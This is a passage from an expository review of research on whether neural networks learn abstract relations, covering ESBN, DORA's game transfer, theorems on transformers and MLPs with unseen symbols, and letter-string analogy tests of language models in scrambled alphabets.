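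Its successor OCRAbs has a front end that codes an object's features and position separately. It did only slightly better than ResNet-50 at judging sameness in new kinds of pictures, so the separate coding helped a little at best. The ESBN and CoRelNet also did poorly with untrained encoders when Kerg and colleagues added distracting background colours. Even with trained encoders, both networks often needed a strong penalty on the encoders' codes to do well.

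Calling the ESBN's method a "shortcut" is too harsh in one respect, because exact sameness is still a relation and the ESBN detects it in kinds of pictures it has never seen. Its controller also uses these matches to apply rules such as ABA to new characters, and most rival networks did this badly with so little training. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the ESBN learns abstract rules directly from images, because the comparison of images is almost entirely built in and works only when "same" means "identical in every pixel".

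### From Breakout to Pong

In *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019) describe DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a model that forms its own units for relations such as "above". They trained it on the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle left and right to hit a ball. They then tested it, with no further training, on Pong, where the paddle moves up and down. A full account appeared in a psychology journal as *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization* (2022).

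DORA does not start from raw pixels. A separate program looks for closed outlines on the screen and gives DORA a list of objects with their location, size and colour. A magnitude such as height is a row of units, with more of them active for a larger value. To compare two magnitudes a and b, the model uses the difference

E = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

If seven units are active for the ball's height and two for the paddle's, E is 5 for the ball and −5 for the paddle. As long as the ball is higher, the signs stay the same wherever the two objects are on the screen. A small circuit learns to turn this signal into features for "more", "less" and "same".

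The model then learns relations by comparing examples, without rewards or labels. Suppose it compares two balls on different screens, each higher than a paddle. Features that the balls share receive input from both and become about twice as active as the rest. A new unit forms its strongest connections to these shared features. Over many comparisons the incidental features drop out, leaving a unit that responds to "higher than something". When this unit keeps occurring together with one for "lower than something", another unit links the two into the relation "above".

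DORA uses timing to distinguish "the ball is above the paddle" from "the paddle is above the ball", which involve the same units. For the first, the unit for "higher than something" fires, then the unit for the ball, then "lower than something", then the paddle. For the second, the ball and the paddle swap places in the sequence. Each role is linked to the object that fires directly after it, so DORA can attach any object to a role without changing the unit for either. The rows of the ESBN's memory serve a similar purpose.

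DORA made random moves in its first 250 games of Breakout and used the screens to learn relations. It then played 1,000 more games with a simple form of reinforcement learning, which records how well each move works in each situation. DORA represented the situations as relations, so it learned rules such as "if the ball is to the right of the paddle, move right".

In its first game of Pong, DORA tried the available moves and described their effects with relations it already had. Moving up increased the paddle's height, just as moving right in Breakout had increased its horizontal position. DORA matched the two moves because both involve the relation "more" and the paddle. It then copied over the rest of the Breakout rule, which gave "if the ball is above the paddle, move up".

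The researchers compared DORA with four other networks and two people who had never played either game. Two of the networks were deep Q-networks, which use rewards to learn which moves to make. One took the screen as input and trained on 31,003 games of Breakout. The other took DORA's list of objects as input and trained on 20,739 games. A third network, which learned from correct moves, also received the list of objects and trained on 4,002 games. The fourth, a graph network, trained on 10,000 games. Each person played 300 games.

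All the networks became at least as good at Breakout as the people. In Pong, DORA played well from the first game and over the first 100, much as the people did, while the other four played badly. After learning Pong, those four had largely lost their ability to play Breakout, but DORA had not.

DORA could also learn relations from pictures instead of a game. After 2,500 comparisons of objects from 300 pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it used those relations to play Breakout and then transferred to Pong as before. In another test, the researchers weakened the inhibition between units that keeps them firing in sequence. When they did this from the start, DORA learned no useful relations and still struggled with Breakout after 20,000 games. DORA also could not transfer to Pong if they weakened the inhibition after it had learned Breakout. DORA therefore needs this timing to attach objects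 to roles, though other networks might do so in some other way.

Doumas and colleagues emphasise that DORA wasn't given the relevant relations in advance, but it had a good deal of other help. It received the screen as a list of objects, with horizontal and vertical position as separate magnitudes that it could compare in the same way. The procedures for finding an analogy and copying a rule across were also built in. The list of objects alone can't explain the result, because two of the networks that failed also received it. But none of the other networks had DORA's procedure for analogies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the transfer comes from learning relations and how much from that procedure.

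The two games are also easy to match, since in both the player mainly has to keep the paddle in line with the ball. Even if DORA had matched "up" with "left" instead of "right", the copied rule would still have moved the paddle towards the ball. *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (Puebla and Doumas, 2022) later added a third game, Demon Attack, to the tests of a follow-up model.

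## Proofs about symbols never seen in training

Every failure so far came from particular networks and training runs, so more data or better settings might have helped. Boix-Adserà and colleagues looked for a more general answer by proving which architectures can apply a pattern to unseen symbols. They found a sharp contrast between MLPs and transformers, but much of it depends on how they encoded the symbols.

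### Templates and wildcards

They build their problems from templates. A template is a string of wildcards, written as Greek letters, sometimes mixed with ordinary symbols. Replacing the wildcards with symbols turns the template into an example. The same wildcard always becomes the same symbol, and different wildcards become different symbols that don't already appear in the template. So ααβST can become QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β are both Q, or QQSST, where β is S, which the template already contains.

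All strings made from the same template share its label. In the same-different task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has −1. A network trained on AA, BB, AB and BA should output a number close to +1 for CC and close to −1 for CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues count a network as generalising only if it is accurate on every string that fits a template, not just on average.

Many familiar tests are template tasks. Telling ABA from ABB requires two templates. Relational match-to-sample requires 40, and distribution-of-three requires 144, because the second row can appear in six orders and the four options in 24. Predicting the output of a short computer program can also be a template task. In one experiment, the program sets one variable to 1 and another to −1 and then prints one of them, and the network is tested on programs whose variables have new names.

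### Why an MLP can't tell CC from CD

The negative theorem applies to MLPs with one-hot inputs. With four symbols and two positions, the network has eight input units, four for each position. CC and CD both turn on the unit for "C in first position". They differ only in the other active unit, which is "C in second position" for CC and "D in second position" for CD.

Neither of these two units is ever on during training, so their weights keep their random starting values. A second network that starts with the two units' weights swapped is just as likely as the first, because all the weights come from the same random distribution. Training changes the rest of both networks in the same way, since no training example involves the swapped units. After training, the second network therefore gives CC the answer that the first gives CD. The average output over all random starts must then be the same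 for CC and CD.

Call this average a. The correct answers are +1 and −1, so the expected squared errors are at least (a − 1)² and (a + 1)². The best compromise is a = 0, where both equal 1. For any two labels y₁ and y₂, the larger of the two errors is at least

¼(y₁ − y₂)²

which is again 1 for the labels +1 and −1. A network that always answered 0 would do no worse on its harder string.

This holds for any number of layers, any step size and any amount of training on other symbols, and also for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The theorem requires templates made only of wildcards. It formalizes Marcus's argument about untrained input units. Weights that solve the task exist, but the proof shows that training can't be relied on to find them.

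### Why a transformer can

For transformers, the result is positive. Given enough varied data, an idealised transformer learns any task of this kind, as long as no string fits two templates, and its error on unseen symbols satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

The left side is the gap between the network's answer to the string x and the correct label of its template z. On the right, n is the number of training examples, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. The bound fails with probability at most δ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The first term on the right comes from possible noise in the training labels. A smaller δ makes it larger, and more examples reduce it.

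The second term depends on the variety of symbols, measured by ρ. This is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears in a string made from any one template. With 100 equally common symbols, a string made from αβ contains any given symbol with probability 2/100, so ρ is 50. With 400 symbols, ρ is 200 and the second term is half as large.

If the only training symbols are A and B, every string made from αβ contains both, so ρ is 1 and the second term stays at C however many examples there are. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about a transformer trained only on AA, BB, AB and BA. It also doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't show how many symbols would be enough.

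The proof treats the network as a kernel method. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, in this case after the network's hidden layers have processed them. The network's answer to a new string is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on these similarities.

In a one-hot MLP, the similarity K of two strings depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both. CC and CD have no symbols in common with AA or AB, so CC is as similar to each training string as CD is, and the network has no basis for giving them different labels. A transformer also compares the symbols within each string, so K(AA, BB) differs from K(AA, BC) even though neither pair has a symbol in common. CC is then nearly as similar to each training string as AA is, and it gets the same label as AA.

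The idealised transformer has one layer, is infinitely wide and trains only its last layer, leaving all other weights random. Its hidden units use a cosine function, which makes the mathematics easier. In experiments with an ordinary two-layer transformer, training only the last layer was enough to transfer ABA and ABB to unseen symbols, though it took more examples and more passes through them than training all the weights.

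Even fully trained transformers needed a surprising amount of data for such simple tasks, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues proposed a small change to the architecture. Put the embeddings of the symbols into the rows of a table X. An attention head (one of several units in a layer that each make their own comparisons) scores all pairs of positions by computing XMXᵀ, where M is a matrix of learned weights. The change is to add a multiple of the identity matrix I to M:

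X(M + aI)Xᵀ = XMXᵀ + aXXᵀ

The table XXᵀ marks which positions hold the same symbol, and the new transformer can give it more weight just by increasing the number a. This change to the transformer reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten on several template tasks.

Pretraining may have a similar effect. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned to distinguish ABA from ABB better when it started from pretrained weights than from random ones, and some of the pretrained model's attention heads had weights that resembled the added aI.

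### Copying an unseen symbol

So far the answers have been numbers. Completing "wo fe ?" requires the network to output a symbol, and for tasks of this kind Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a negative result for transformers as well. In the simplest such task, the template and the label are both α, so the network only has to repeat its input. It trains on A, B and C and is tested on D.

With only one symbol in the input, attention has nothing to choose between. A simplified transformer then multiplies the symbol's embedding e by a matrix V and scores each possible answer by the inner product of the result with that answer's embedding. The score of the correct answer to D is e_D · Ve_D. Early training on A, B and C adds roughly

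η(e_A e_Aᵀ + e_B e_Bᵀ + e_C e_Cᵀ)

to V, where η is a small number. This raises the score of D by

η[(e_A · e_D)² + (e_B · e_D)² + (e_C · e_D)²]

Random embeddings of length 1 are almost at right angles when they have many dimensions. With d dimensions, the squared inner product of two different embeddings averages 1/d. The score of D therefore rises by about 0.03η with 100 dimensions and 0.0003η with 10,000, while the score for copying A rises by about η. Large transformers have more dimensions, so they are worse at copying unseen symbols, even though larger models usually do better. The proof covers only the start of training, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw the same trend in fully trained networks.

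They fix this by replacing V with V + bI, where b is another single learned number. This adds b(e_D · e_D) = b to the score for copying D, and the same amount to the scores for copying A, B and C, so the value of b learned from training on A also applies to D. Marcus's digit network failed because it had no shared copying weight like this. In longer inputs, the bI term copies whichever symbol the head attends to.

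Adding a and b to every head of GPT-2 adds 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia articles, this change lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

### When several symbols are new

The copying theorem has only one unseen symbol. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that a version of the remedy breaks down when there are several. They trained transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 20 statements and 40 rules. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, which meant copying symbols. The researchers kept 100 symbols out of training for the tests.

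A standard transformer failed with even one unseen symbol, which it either left out of its reasoning or replaced with a familiar one. Separate copying heads fixed this when the network had trained on 9,600 symbols. Networks trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could also handle an unseen symbol early in training but later lost the ability. When all the symbols in a puzzle were unseen, copying heads alone failed at every vocabulary size.

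Lazić and colleagues traced at least part of this failure to the vectors that represent the unseen symbols in the output layer. None of these symbols is ever a correct answer, so training pushes all their vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also wears away the random differences they started with. For plain gradient descent, the researchers prove that a step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

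1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, η is the step size, r is the greatest length that the network's final hidden vector can have, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol. Once the network fits its training data, p is close to 0, and every step brings the vectors closer together. These transformers also use the same vectors for their input, so two unseen symbols end up looking almost identical to the network. In the experiments, the vectors became similar even without weight decay, so the proof can't be the full explanation.

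Keeping all the embeddings at their random starting values prevented the collapse, and the networks could then handle puzzles made entirely of unseen symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked, given enough training symbols or copying heads. Neither is very practical for a general language model, which benefits from learning its embeddings.

Google's Gemma 3 models show signs of the same problem. Their vocabulary includes 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, with one billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. In the largest model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens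 as symbols, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. So if a language model fails with tokens it has never seen, it may be because it can't tell them apart.

### MLPs with a shared code

The negative theorem for MLPs depends on one-hot codes even more directly. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, point out that it no longer applies if each symbol is first embedded, as is normal in modern networks. The network then has no separate unit for "C in second position" that the proof could swap with one for "D in second position". One could still swap the names C and D before the embedding step, but this turns CC into DD, which has the same label.

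Using the same embedding for both positions seems to be what matters. The first layer of a one-hot MLP also turns each symbol into a list of numbers, but it uses a different list for each position. The codes for C in first and second position therefore have nothing in common, and training on A and B can't connect them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave their transformers a shared embedding and their MLPs none, so their two theorems differ in how symbols are encoded as well as in architecture.

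Tong and Pehlevan tested this on the same-different task, using an MLP with an embedding layer and four hidden layers of 256 units. They trained it on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the unseen symbols was clearly above chance when the full set had more than about 512 symbols, and almost perfect when it had more than 4,096. So the MLP needed roughly 2,000 training symbols to master the task, but it did learn what the theorem seemed to rule out.

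They also compared MLPs with transformers on three tasks that use points in a plane instead of symbols. In match-to-sample, the network receives five points evenly spaced around a circle and has to pick the one closest to a sixth. In the "sphere oddball" task, five points belong to a random cluster, and the network has to find a sixth that lies too far from it. In the "line oddball" task, five points lie on a line and the oddball lies off it. The circle, cluster or line changes from problem to problem, so the network can't rely on fixed positions.

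For the same amount of computation, MLPs beat transformers by a wide margin on the first two tasks and by a little on the third. MLPs also still did well when the circle in match-to-sample was larger or smaller than in training, while transformers quickly got worse. In the cluster task, the oddball was always displaced by 5 units in training. At greater distances, the MLPs remained perfect while the transformers' accuracy fell.

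A third kind of network had a relational bottleneck, so its output layer received only inner products between points. It learned the first two tasks with the least computation. In the cluster task, if positions are measured from the average of all six points, a point's inner product with itself is its squared distance from that average, and the point with the largest value is usually the oddball. The same network failed completely on the line task. A point can be far from the centre and still lie on the line, so the network has to combine several inner products, and a single output layer wasn't enough for that. With two more layers after the bottleneck, it solved the task. A bottleneck therefore helps only if the relations it lets through suit the problem, or if later layers can work out the rest.

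None of the networks had learned match-to-sample in full generality. In training, the five points always came in clockwise order, and when Tong and Pehlevan shuffled them in the test, every network did badly. This included the network with the bottleneck, which only had to pick the largest of five inner products, a rule that works in any order. It had evidently learned something that depended on the order, which its training did not penalise.

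The comparison may also understate how well transformers can do. Those in this study had one attention head per layer, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues got better results on ABA and ABB with several heads. All the networks could also train on unlimited fresh examples, and Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data are scarce.

They also suggest why an MLP might succeed on new inputs. It must be nearly right on them if its output changes smoothly, it is accurate on the training examples, and every new input lies close to a training example with a similar label. In the worst case, the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the input, which could explain why MLPs have trouble with pictures. But a network that succeeded for this reason would be relying on similarity to its training examples, so it would not need to have learned the relation.

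### How much the network changes in training

The same pair of researchers later looked at what makes an MLP learn sameness itself. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) argue that it depends on how much the network's internal representations change during training. They study an MLP with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/(γ√d)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

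where x contains the embeddings of two symbols, each with d numbers, and φ sets negative values to zero. The number γ controls what they call richness. When γ is tiny, the network multiplies its output by a huge factor, so very small changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data. The hidden layer then stays almost as it was at the start, and researchers call this "lazy" training. With γ = 1, the hidden layer has to change substantially, which makes the training "rich".

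Four hidden units are enough for a rough solution. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sums of the numbers in the two embeddings. The units can compute

f = |s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|

where ρ is now just a large positive number, and a positive result means "same". For identical symbols the second term vanishes and f is positive. For different symbols the second term usually wins. With random embeddings, the answer for different symbols is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ is 10. It goes wrong when two different symbols happen to have similar sums, as (1, 4) and (2, 3) do. A larger network can avoid most of these accidents by using many units that weight the numbers differently.

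Richly trained networks find a solution of this kind. Hidden units that push the answer towards "same" end up with matching weights for the two symbols, and units that push towards "different" end up with opposite weights. From an approximate model of the training process, Tong and Pehlevan estimate the accuracy on unseen symbols after training on L symbols as

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

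where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The formula gives 91% for three training symbols and 97% for five, whatever the length of the embeddings. Simulations agreed closely with it.

Lazily trained networks can also learn the task, but by a cruder method. For example, they can use the fact that the sum of all the input numbers has twice the variance for identical pairs. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of a very wide lazy network falls at least as fast as exp(−L/d²), up to a constant factor, where L is the number of training symbols and d is the length of the embeddings. Doubling d may therefore require up to four times as many training symbols.

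Both networks were MLPs with embeddings, yet the number of symbols was five here and about 2,000 in the 2024 experiment. Richness may not be the only reason, since the networks also differed in depth and other settings, but the comparison shows that a failure with a few hundred symbols is weak evidence about the architecture.

The theory also held up fairly well on pictures. Tong and Pehlevan trained the same kind of MLP on Kim and colleagues' task with two squares of random pixels. Rich networks learned it from fewer patterns than lazy ones and did equally well on larger images, where many of the convolutional networks had failed. However, Tong and Pehlevan's squares could appear only in the cells of a coarse grid, which leaves far fewer arrangements to learn. Rich networks were also better at recognising rotated copies of shapes made from five squares. In a third task, the network had to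 judge whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing, using kinds absent from its training. More richness generally helped here too, but the richest network did worst, perhaps because it had memorised individual photographs.

In these terms, the transformer in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' positive theorem is lazy, because its hidden layers never change. Training all the weights took fewer examples in their experiments, possibly because the hidden layers could then change.

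### One example among many categories

A transformer can solve template tasks with fixed hidden layers because attention already makes the comparison these tasks need. *A Model of One-Shot Generalization* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) describes a task for which no fixed measure of similarity is good enough. In the paper, "one-shot generalization" means that a learner correctly classifies a new item when the training set contains only one comparable example.

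Their illustration uses 12 food words, divided into three concepts (vegetables, dairy products and meat). One training sentence is "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek", and the test sentence is "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce". Both follow the sequence dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable, so they belong to the same category, but they have different words in every position. No other training sentence follows this sequence. The learner isn't given the concept for each word and has to infer which words belong together from the rest of the training set, where other sequences of concepts occur several times with different words.

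In the full version, sentences have nine words from a vocabulary of 150, the words fall into five concepts, and there are 1,000 categories. Each category has five training sentences that follow one sequence of concepts and a single one that follows another. The test uses new sentences that follow the second sequence.

A nearest-neighbour kernel method gives each test sentence the label of the most similar training sentence, using a measure of similarity chosen in advance. It is the purest form of the similarity-based learner in the syllable example. Laurent and colleagues first proved that every such method gets at least 24% of the test sentences wrong, however large the training set, and then raised this bound to 98.4%. In practice, the best possible kernel was right 0.7% of the time. This kernel measures similarity by counting the ways of dividing the vocabulary into concepts that would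 give both sentences the same sequence.

A simple neural network scored 99.8%. It applies the same small MLP to every word and passes the results to a second MLP, which chooses the category. Training gives words from the same concept similar codes, so the codes for "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce" are close to those for the sentence with cheese. A nearest-neighbour method using the network's learned codes scored 99.9%, so the second MLP is not essential. Laurent and colleagues show this only by experiment and have no proof that such networks must succeed.

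The task is easier than a template task in one respect, because every test word also appears in training. The network also learns a property of each word, its concept, rather than a relation between the words in a sentence. Someone who already knew the concepts could write a fixed similarity measure that was always right, but no architecture contains the information that yogurt and butter share a concept.

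## Letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets

A language model learns the order of the alphabet from its training text, much as the network in the food task learned that yogurt goes with butter. This complicates the letter-string puzzle, one of the best-known one-example tests. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced it in the 1980s to study how people make analogies. A typical puzzle is "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Most people answer "ijl", because the last letter of the example changed to the next letter of the alphabet.

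The relation here is "next in order". The letters c and d don't themselves show that one follows the other, so the solver has to know the order. A language model's training text contains "i j k l" many times, and it may also include web pages about these puzzles. The answer "ijl" could therefore come from a general grasp of "next" or from memory of what follows k.

A made-up alphabet distinguishes the two. The experimenter prints it at the top of the question and tells the solver to use it. Several studies use one that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j" and ends "p d i c s e", with the other nine letters jumbled in between.

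Suppose that "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", and the solver must change "p d i c" the same way. In this scrambled alphabet, n comes directly after t, so the last letter has changed to the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is "p d i s". A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet answers "p d i d", so memory produces a particular wrong answer instead of a random one, as in a reversed-role test. The rule "change the last letter to n" fits the example just as well, and a solver who follows it answers "p d i n".

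*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the name "counterfactual task" for a familiar task with an altered convention, such as addition in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on the altered task as on the usual one, so a lower score suggests that it relies on patterns specific to the usual task. This assumes that the alteration doesn't make the task harder in some other way, and the debate over letter strings has mostly been about whether it does.

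### GPT-3 against students

The argument began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. (Taylor Webb also designed the ESBN.) They gave letter strings in the ordinary alphabet to 57 students and to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. The puzzles used six kinds of change:

- adding the next letter to a sequence
- replacing the last letter with the one after it
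- replacing the first letter with the one before it
- removing a repeated letter
- repairing a sequence that contains a wrong letter
- sorting letters into order

In harder versions, the second string also looked different from the first. It might run backwards, double every letter or use numbers.

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, and the same kinds of puzzle tended to be difficult for both. GPT-3 also did well when the second string was made of words, as in "if abc becomes abd, what does 'cold cool warm' become?" Nobody had trained it specifically for these puzzles, so Webb and his co-authors concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from general training on text.

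### Lower scores in unfamiliar alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training. They made the scrambled alphabet above and also widened the step from one letter to two, so that "b f z t" would become "b f z j". GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. In those two, every letter of the answer is already in the question, so the model doesn't have to find a new one.

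Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and wrote 420 puzzles for each of these four levels and 420 for the ordinary alphabet. They added 40 puzzles with invented alphabets of symbols. All the puzzles were of the simplest type, in which the two strings differ only in their letters.

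Across all the alphabets, people scored 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well no matter how many letters had moved. The models did worse in scrambled alphabets than in the ordinary one, and worse still with symbols.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could use a scrambled alphabet at all by asking which letter comes directly before or after a given one. GPT-4 was almost always right. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 76–85% of the time when the scrambling had affected the pair. So the models could mostly identify adjacent letters in the new order, but often failed to use that order to solve a puzzle.

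*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended their earlier work and found that people's advantage was much smaller on harder puzzles. When the second string differed from the first in one further way, such as running backwards, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%. With three such differences, the scores were 26% and 20%. The contrast between people who generalise and models that don't therefore holds mainly for the easiest puzzles.

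The same study tested number grids with one missing entry. GPT-4 scored 81% on the original grids and 79% when symbols replaced the digits. The symbol grids left out rules about increasing or decreasing numbers, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules concern which items repeat or combine, as identity rules do. GPT-4 seemed able to handle such rules with unusual symbols, and its weakness seemed more specific to unfamiliar orders. But its score fell to 48% when the missing entry could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the end, while people did slightly better. That change introduced no new symbols or order, so GPT-4 was also sensitive to the layout of the question.

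### Counting or analogy

Webb and his co-authors replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025). They argued that a scrambled alphabet makes the solver convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and that language models count badly. A low score might then reflect poor counting and reveal little about analogy.

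To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. For "b f z t", such code gives the positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, and for the changed string it gives 6, 7, 8 and 10, so the last number has gone up by one. The same change turns the positions of "p d i c" from 21, 22, 23 and 24 into 21, 22, 23 and 25, which the code converts back into "p d i s".

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code, but did about as well as the 196 people in the study when it could run code. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped less. GPT-4 also did badly when asked how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, answering correctly 10.8% of the time for distances of up to two places.

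Hodel and West's puzzles were already online when OpenAI collected the training data for this GPT-4 model. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) therefore repeated the test with a second scrambled alphabet in an earlier version of their paper, and got nearly the same results. GPT-4 used code and looked at positions without being told to do either.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the explanation. Solving the puzzle above only requires seeing that n is next to t and then finding the letter next to c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter of the scrambled alphabet. They also pointed out that Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to exclude arithmetic.

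The code experiment can't show whether the network alone had a general relation "next" that poor counting kept it from using, because code changes two things at once. It does the counting, and it also replaces an unfamiliar sequence with a very familiar one, the whole numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this second point but see it as a strength, since people also solve new problems by turning them into ones they know. That is a fair defence of GPT-4 with code as a complete system.

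The two sides' checks on GPT-4 measured different skills, so their results don't conflict. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could apply a relation when told which one to use. Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and found that it usually couldn't say how they were related, though they used a later version of GPT-4, which may account for some of the difference. A letter puzzle requires both skills, because the solver has to work out the relation from the example and then apply it. If GPT-4 had trouble working out the relation, "counting" is too narrow a name for the problem, at least when the two letters are neighbours.

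### Answers that follow another rule

Some of the errors on both sides were reasonable answers. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's repair puzzles, "b f g h i" becomes "e f g h i", and the solver has to change "h i r k l" in the same way. The expected answer is "h i j k l", which replaces the out-of-place r with j. Some people instead answered "e i r k l" because they took the rule to be "change the first letter to e".

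In a sample of wrong answers, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. In the 2024 version of the reply, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles but none of the 20 repair puzzles, although 16 of its 20 wrong answers to those followed a valid alternative rule. A score on these puzzles therefore partly measures whether the solver's inductive bias favours the same rule as the researchers.

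### Children and short lists

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) used easier puzzles and shorter alphabets. Each person attempted five puzzles with ordinary letters, five with Greek letters and five with a short list of keyboard symbols. The children were seven to nine years old. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

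| Group or model | Ordinary letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored well above the children with ordinary letters but well below them with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama had trouble doing this with the symbol list, which could explain its low puzzle score there. Claude 3.5 did it about equally well with all three alphabets, yet its puzzle scores still fell, so something other than finding the neighbouring symbol must have gone wrong. This fits with *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), which found no shared internal representation of "next" in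 a smaller Llama model.

The models could answer in at most ten tokens, so they had no room to work through a puzzle in writing. Lewis and Mitchell had also asked for immediate answers, because the original claim about GPT-3 was about such answers.

### The models of 2026

Newer models went largely untested on these puzzles for some time. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) still knew of no systematic assessment of systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogies. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on the scrambled alphabet from the earlier dispute. They gave each model 1,200 puzzles. For each of the six kinds of change, 100 puzzles used a step of one letter and 100 used a step of two. The table gives the percentage correct.

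| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

GPT-5.4 made only 21 mistakes in 1,200 puzzles, apparently without a tool for running code. This refutes any general claim that language models can't apply "next" to an alphabet in an unfamiliar order. It doesn't show that Webb and colleagues were right about GPT-4, because a model that reasons before it answers can do much of what the code did by writing out each letter's position.

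Long and colleagues took the human score for a step of two, 51.5%, from the 2025 reply. Four of the five models scored higher, and GLM-5.3 scored far lower. The human score is a weak basis for comparison, though, because it comes from 97 people who each attempted six puzzles online, and some of the answers marked wrong probably followed reasonable alternative rules.

An overall score can also obscure much weaker results on one kind of puzzle. With a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the repair puzzles but averaged about 75% on the other five kinds. Kimi-K3 solved 48% of the repair puzzles and about 93% of the rest. Long and colleagues don't explain why. The models may have been following alternative rules, as GPT-4 did, but the researchers counted only exact matches with the expected answer.

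All the puzzles used one alphabet, which had been public since 2023, so a model could have been trained on that alphabet or even on the puzzles. Webb and colleagues had tested a second alphabet as a precaution. The same check would have been useful here, where the scores are much higher.

### Why the scores say little about architecture

The models in the table differ in size, training data and how much they reason before answering, so their scores can't be read simply as a ranking of designs. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort and ran the other four models at their providers' default settings. With a step of one letter, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at low effort and 99.17% at high effort. That difference of almost ten points is larger than its lead over Kimi-K3, and at low effort GPT-5.4 would have come second.

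GLM-5.3 was the slowest model, taking 64 seconds per puzzle compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 at high effort. Response time also depends on the provider's computers, so comparing it is no substitute for giving the models a matched budget.

The older results have the same problem. GPT-4's score rose from 21.7% to about the human level when it could run code, with no change to the network. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3, and Lewis and Mitchell suspect that chat training weakened its ability to solve the puzzles. All these models are transformers of some kind, so scores can vary widely within one broad architecture. To find out what one part of the design contributes, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping the training data, size and reasoning budget the same. Nobody outside the companies can do that with a finished commercial model.

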